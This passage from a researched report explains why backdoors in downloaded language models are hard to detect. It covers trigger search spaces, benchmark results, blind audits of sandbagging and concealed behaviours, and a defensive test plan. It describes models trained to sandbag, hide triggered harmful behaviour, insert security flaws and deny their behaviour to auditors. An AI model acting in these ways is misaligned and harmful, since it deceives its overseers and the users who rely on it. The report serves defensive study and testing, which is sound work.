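and a tester who tried 1,000 of them a second would need almost 4,000 years to finish. A suite of 10,000 prompts, each 200 tokens long, contains at most 1.98 million three-token sequences. The chance that one of them is the trigger is about 1 in 63 million. Real vocabularies can be larger. The largest in Khilar's study had 151,665 tokens, which allows about 28 times as many sequences as 50,000.

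This calculation overstates the difficulty for a tester who does more than guess. Many backdoors react to fragments or variants of the trigger, as Lelle's adapter did to almost any RFC, and some detectors search for the attacker's intended answer or examine the weights instead. But the calculation understates the difficulty when the trigger is not a short string, because multiplying vocabulary sizes can't count the possible triggers. Matsuoka lists triggers that depend on the name of a connected tool, an agent's permissions or what has built up over several turns of conversation.

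A test that contains the trigger can still miss the backdoor if the scoring measures something else. If the invoice assistant gives false totals for one supplier, a question about that supplier activates the backdoor, but a classifier that checks for harmful content will pass the answer. Many specialised detectors have a similar weakness. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that several older methods assume a certain form of trigger or need labelled examples of the bad behaviour.

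Ordinary test scores may also give no warning of a backdoor. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into open chat models and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, with and without the trigger. They averaged the backdoored models' results over five ways of poisoning the training data.

| Model | Original | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
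|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 33% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 11% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 58% | 89% |

A tester who ran a refusal test without the trigger would have found nothing wrong with the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoored Mistral models complied less often than the original, so a tester comparing the two would have preferred the tampered one. The smaller Llama 2 model got noticeably worse, but only someone who knew the original's score could tell, because its score of 33% still looked slightly safer than that of an untouched Llama 3 8B. Lelle's poisoned filter was even harder to catch because its accuracy on ordinary messages exactly matched that of a clean filter.

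An attacker can also tune a model to pass a published test. Mazeika and colleagues divide their behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and bar developers of attacks and defences from tuning on the test set. That rule keeps honest researchers' results comparable, but a malicious publisher has no reason to follow it. OWASP warns about such tuning but still recommends extensive red teaming when a firm chooses a third-party model.

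The deployed model may differ from the one tested. A team might test the full-precision weights and then install a four-bit copy, a difference that Egashira and colleagues exploited. An administrator may add an adapter after the test, or a publisher may replace the chat template, as Mir2k did days after uploading the models. Connecting a new tool server also changes the model's context. Matsuoka concludes that tests in a chat window cannot certify how the same weights will behave inside an agent.

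*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that inserts security flaws into code when it infers that it is working alongside other agents. A tester who gave it programming tasks one at a time, with no other agents in the context, would see ordinary code.

A firm that uses a model through an API has no access to its files, so it cannot scan them, compare the weights with the base model's or read the template. The provider may also change any of these without the firm knowing. The firm can still test the model's behaviour, and it can run BAIT if the provider reveals token probabilities.

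When one team checks files and another tests behaviour, neither may be responsible for catching some kinds of tampering. In Promptfoo's announcement of ModelAudit, an engineer recalls that the company could test how an application behaved at runtime but had no way to tell whether the model files were safe to load. One company's account doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests how a backdoor in the weights might get through. If the file team finds no malicious code and the behaviour team finds no unusual answers, each can reasonably report that the model passed.

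### What the suites do well

Measuring misuse requires fixed conditions. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers a tester allows can change an attack's success rate by up to 30%, which made earlier studies nearly impossible to compare. Using the same list of behaviours and the same answer length makes results comparable. But a fixed public list is a poor way to look for a secret trigger, so a single suite would struggle to both measure misuse and detect tampering well.

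File scanners and signature checks suit many kinds of tampering better than red-teaming does, because comparing hashes can reveal in seconds a change that might take thousands of prompts to discover.

Behaviour tests can also catch tampering that is active in ordinary use. Anyone who ran almost any test on Mir2k's finished models and read the answers would probably have noticed that they began with PowerShell. Most question sets also contain the timdedid trigger, "What is". Automated scoring might have missed both, since a refusal classifier wouldn't flag a stray command. Both attacks were real, and much easier to activate than the backdoors in most laboratory studies.

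### Tests with planted backdoors

Unlike the general suites, BackdoorLLM plants its own backdoors, so the triggers are known. It covers eight attacks in more than 200 experiments. Some of the attacks change the training data or edit the weights, and an attacker could upload the resulting model to a hub. Others fall outside the supply chain because they require access to the running system, either to put misleading worked examples in the prompt or to alter the model's activations.

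The benchmark is most useful for comparing defences. Li and colleagues tested six defences on Llama 2 7B against two types of backdoor, one that makes the model refuse ordinary requests and one that makes it comply with harmful ones. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five poisoning methods.

| Defence | False refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Further fine-tuning | 38% | 84% |
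| Quantization | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changed decoding | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

The 84% figure for harmful compliance without a defence comes from the benchmark's main results. The benchmark's comparison of defences gives 96%, but the five figures behind that average are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those reported for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text. Every defence appears to help a little if the baseline is 96%, but only CleanGen does if it is 84%.

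A defence that removes one kind of backdoor may not work against another. CROW, for example, almost eliminated false refusals but did not reduce harmful compliance. BackdoorLLM measures attacks and defences on models whose backdoors are already known, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular download is safe.

TrojAI, a programme run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, came closer to the user's situation. It began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. Evaluation teams built models with and without hidden triggers. Other teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models those teams had never seen.

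Detectors that analysed weights were fast and did best on small models, when clean reference models were available, but their performance fell sharply on large models. Methods that searched for the trigger took more computing time but were arguably the most successful, especially as the models grew. Detectors developed for images often failed on language, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

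TrojAI also included some clean models trained on examples that contained the trigger but had the correct label. Petrowitsch and colleagues later adopted this kind of control.

The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, when they learn a misleading shortcut from their training data. Attackers can exploit these "natural trojans" too. A tester who finds a phrase that makes a model misbehave has therefore found a problem, but not proof that someone planted it.

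Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs and newer triggers are too subtle. That is too strong for backdoors with fixed answers, since BAIT and Microsoft's scanner found most of these in their developers' tests. The conclusion is more accurate for triggers based on an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

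### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden behaviour and another has to find it without being told what it is. The auditors' position resembles that of someone who has downloaded a suspicious model, although auditors usually know that something may be hidden and have more time than most users.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one such contest. The planted behaviour was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. The attacking team trained five models. Two did badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the defenders.

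The defenders spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers and activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labeling all three honest ones as sandbagging. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average.

The defenders' best tool was training the model on correct answers, and a single example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Someone looking for a security backdoor could not easily use this method because they would not know which task to demonstrate.

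Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. The result also doesn't transfer directly to backdoors, because a sandbagging model performs poorly whenever the password is absent. The defenders could therefore see the poor performance throughout, but they had no way to tell it from a real lack of ability.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which made many more trials possible. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and then trained them not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

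The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with its best additional tool. That tool has a second language model write many opening passages, which the suspect model continues as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Tools that examine the model's internals did less well overall, so having the weights does not guarantee a successful audit.

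These rates are probably higher than a search for a real backdoor would achieve. The agent could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success. Behaviours such as flattery also appear in everyday answers, without a secret trigger. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

The training method also made a large difference. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all on those with the stronger training against confession. Most of the backdoors in the experiments described earlier were also trained on examples.

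A narrow trigger makes an audit harder. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty to one politician in language models. Auditors using five questioning techniques detected nothing until they knew which politician it was. Even then, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model.

Auditors can also miss important details of a behaviour even when they identify its subject. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the auditor examined both AuditBench models and "students" trained to imitate them. It could identify a behaviour from fewer of the students' answers. For one behaviour, it usually reported that the model promoted animal welfare but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. The researchers chose which version of each student to audit using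 their knowledge of the real behaviour, so an auditor without that knowledge might do worse.

The most encouraging result comes from *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*. A blind auditor compared code that the model wrote alone with code it wrote among other agents, and named the right trigger in 9 of 10 runs. It never named that trigger for a clean model. But when asked only whether the model had a hidden policy, the auditor almost always answered yes, so the useful evidence came from comparing the same kind of task in two settings. The trial covered only one backdoored and one clean model, and the auditor's samples already included the setting that activated the backdoor, which a user would have to think of first.

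### A test plan for a downloaded model

The developer of the invoice assistant could combine these methods as follows:

1. Record a hash of every part that will be deployed, including the quantized weights, adapter, chat template and tool definitions. Test that exact combination, and repeat the tests when any part changes.
2. Check signatures, scan the files for code, and read the template and tool descriptions before running the model.
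3. Run the same tasks on the deployed combination and on versions with one suspect part removed or replaced by a trusted one.
4. Vary the circumstances that an attacker might care about, such as supplier names, dates, file paths, available tools and the presence of other agents.
5. Score what the assistant does as well as what it writes, including the arguments of its tool calls, the recipients of its emails and the security of its code.
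6. Plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether the tests find it. Run them on a clean copy too, to count false alarms.

In the third step, the developer should start from the full combination and replace one suspect part at a time with a trusted one. Some attacks need two parts, such as a hostile template and a tool that can run commands, and she would never see them if she started from a trusted system and added one suspect part at a time. With four suspect parts and 500 tasks, testing the full combination and the four versions with one part replaced takes 2,500 runs, compared with 8,000 for all 16 combinations.

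She should also expect harmless differences, because an adapter is supposed to change the answers and quantization always changes some of them. She can use the clean copy in the last step to estimate how much variation is normal.

Choosing test cases systematically can save a great deal of work. Suppose the firm has 1,000 suppliers and the backdoor reacts to one of them. If each test names a supplier at random, 500 tests have only a 39% chance of including the right one, because

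1 − (1 − 1/1,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

and she would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. Naming every supplier once takes 1,000 tests and is certain to include it. One test per supplier is enough only if the backdoor always works. If it succeeds 40% of the time, and each attempt is independent, five tests per supplier would reveal it about 92% of the time, for a total of 5,000 runs.

The plan would still miss a random string that only the attacker knows, since no list of suppliers or dates would include it. It would also miss any harm that the developer did not think to score. If the trusted reference model has the same backdoor, comparing the two models will show no difference. A remote tool server can pass every test and run different code the next day.
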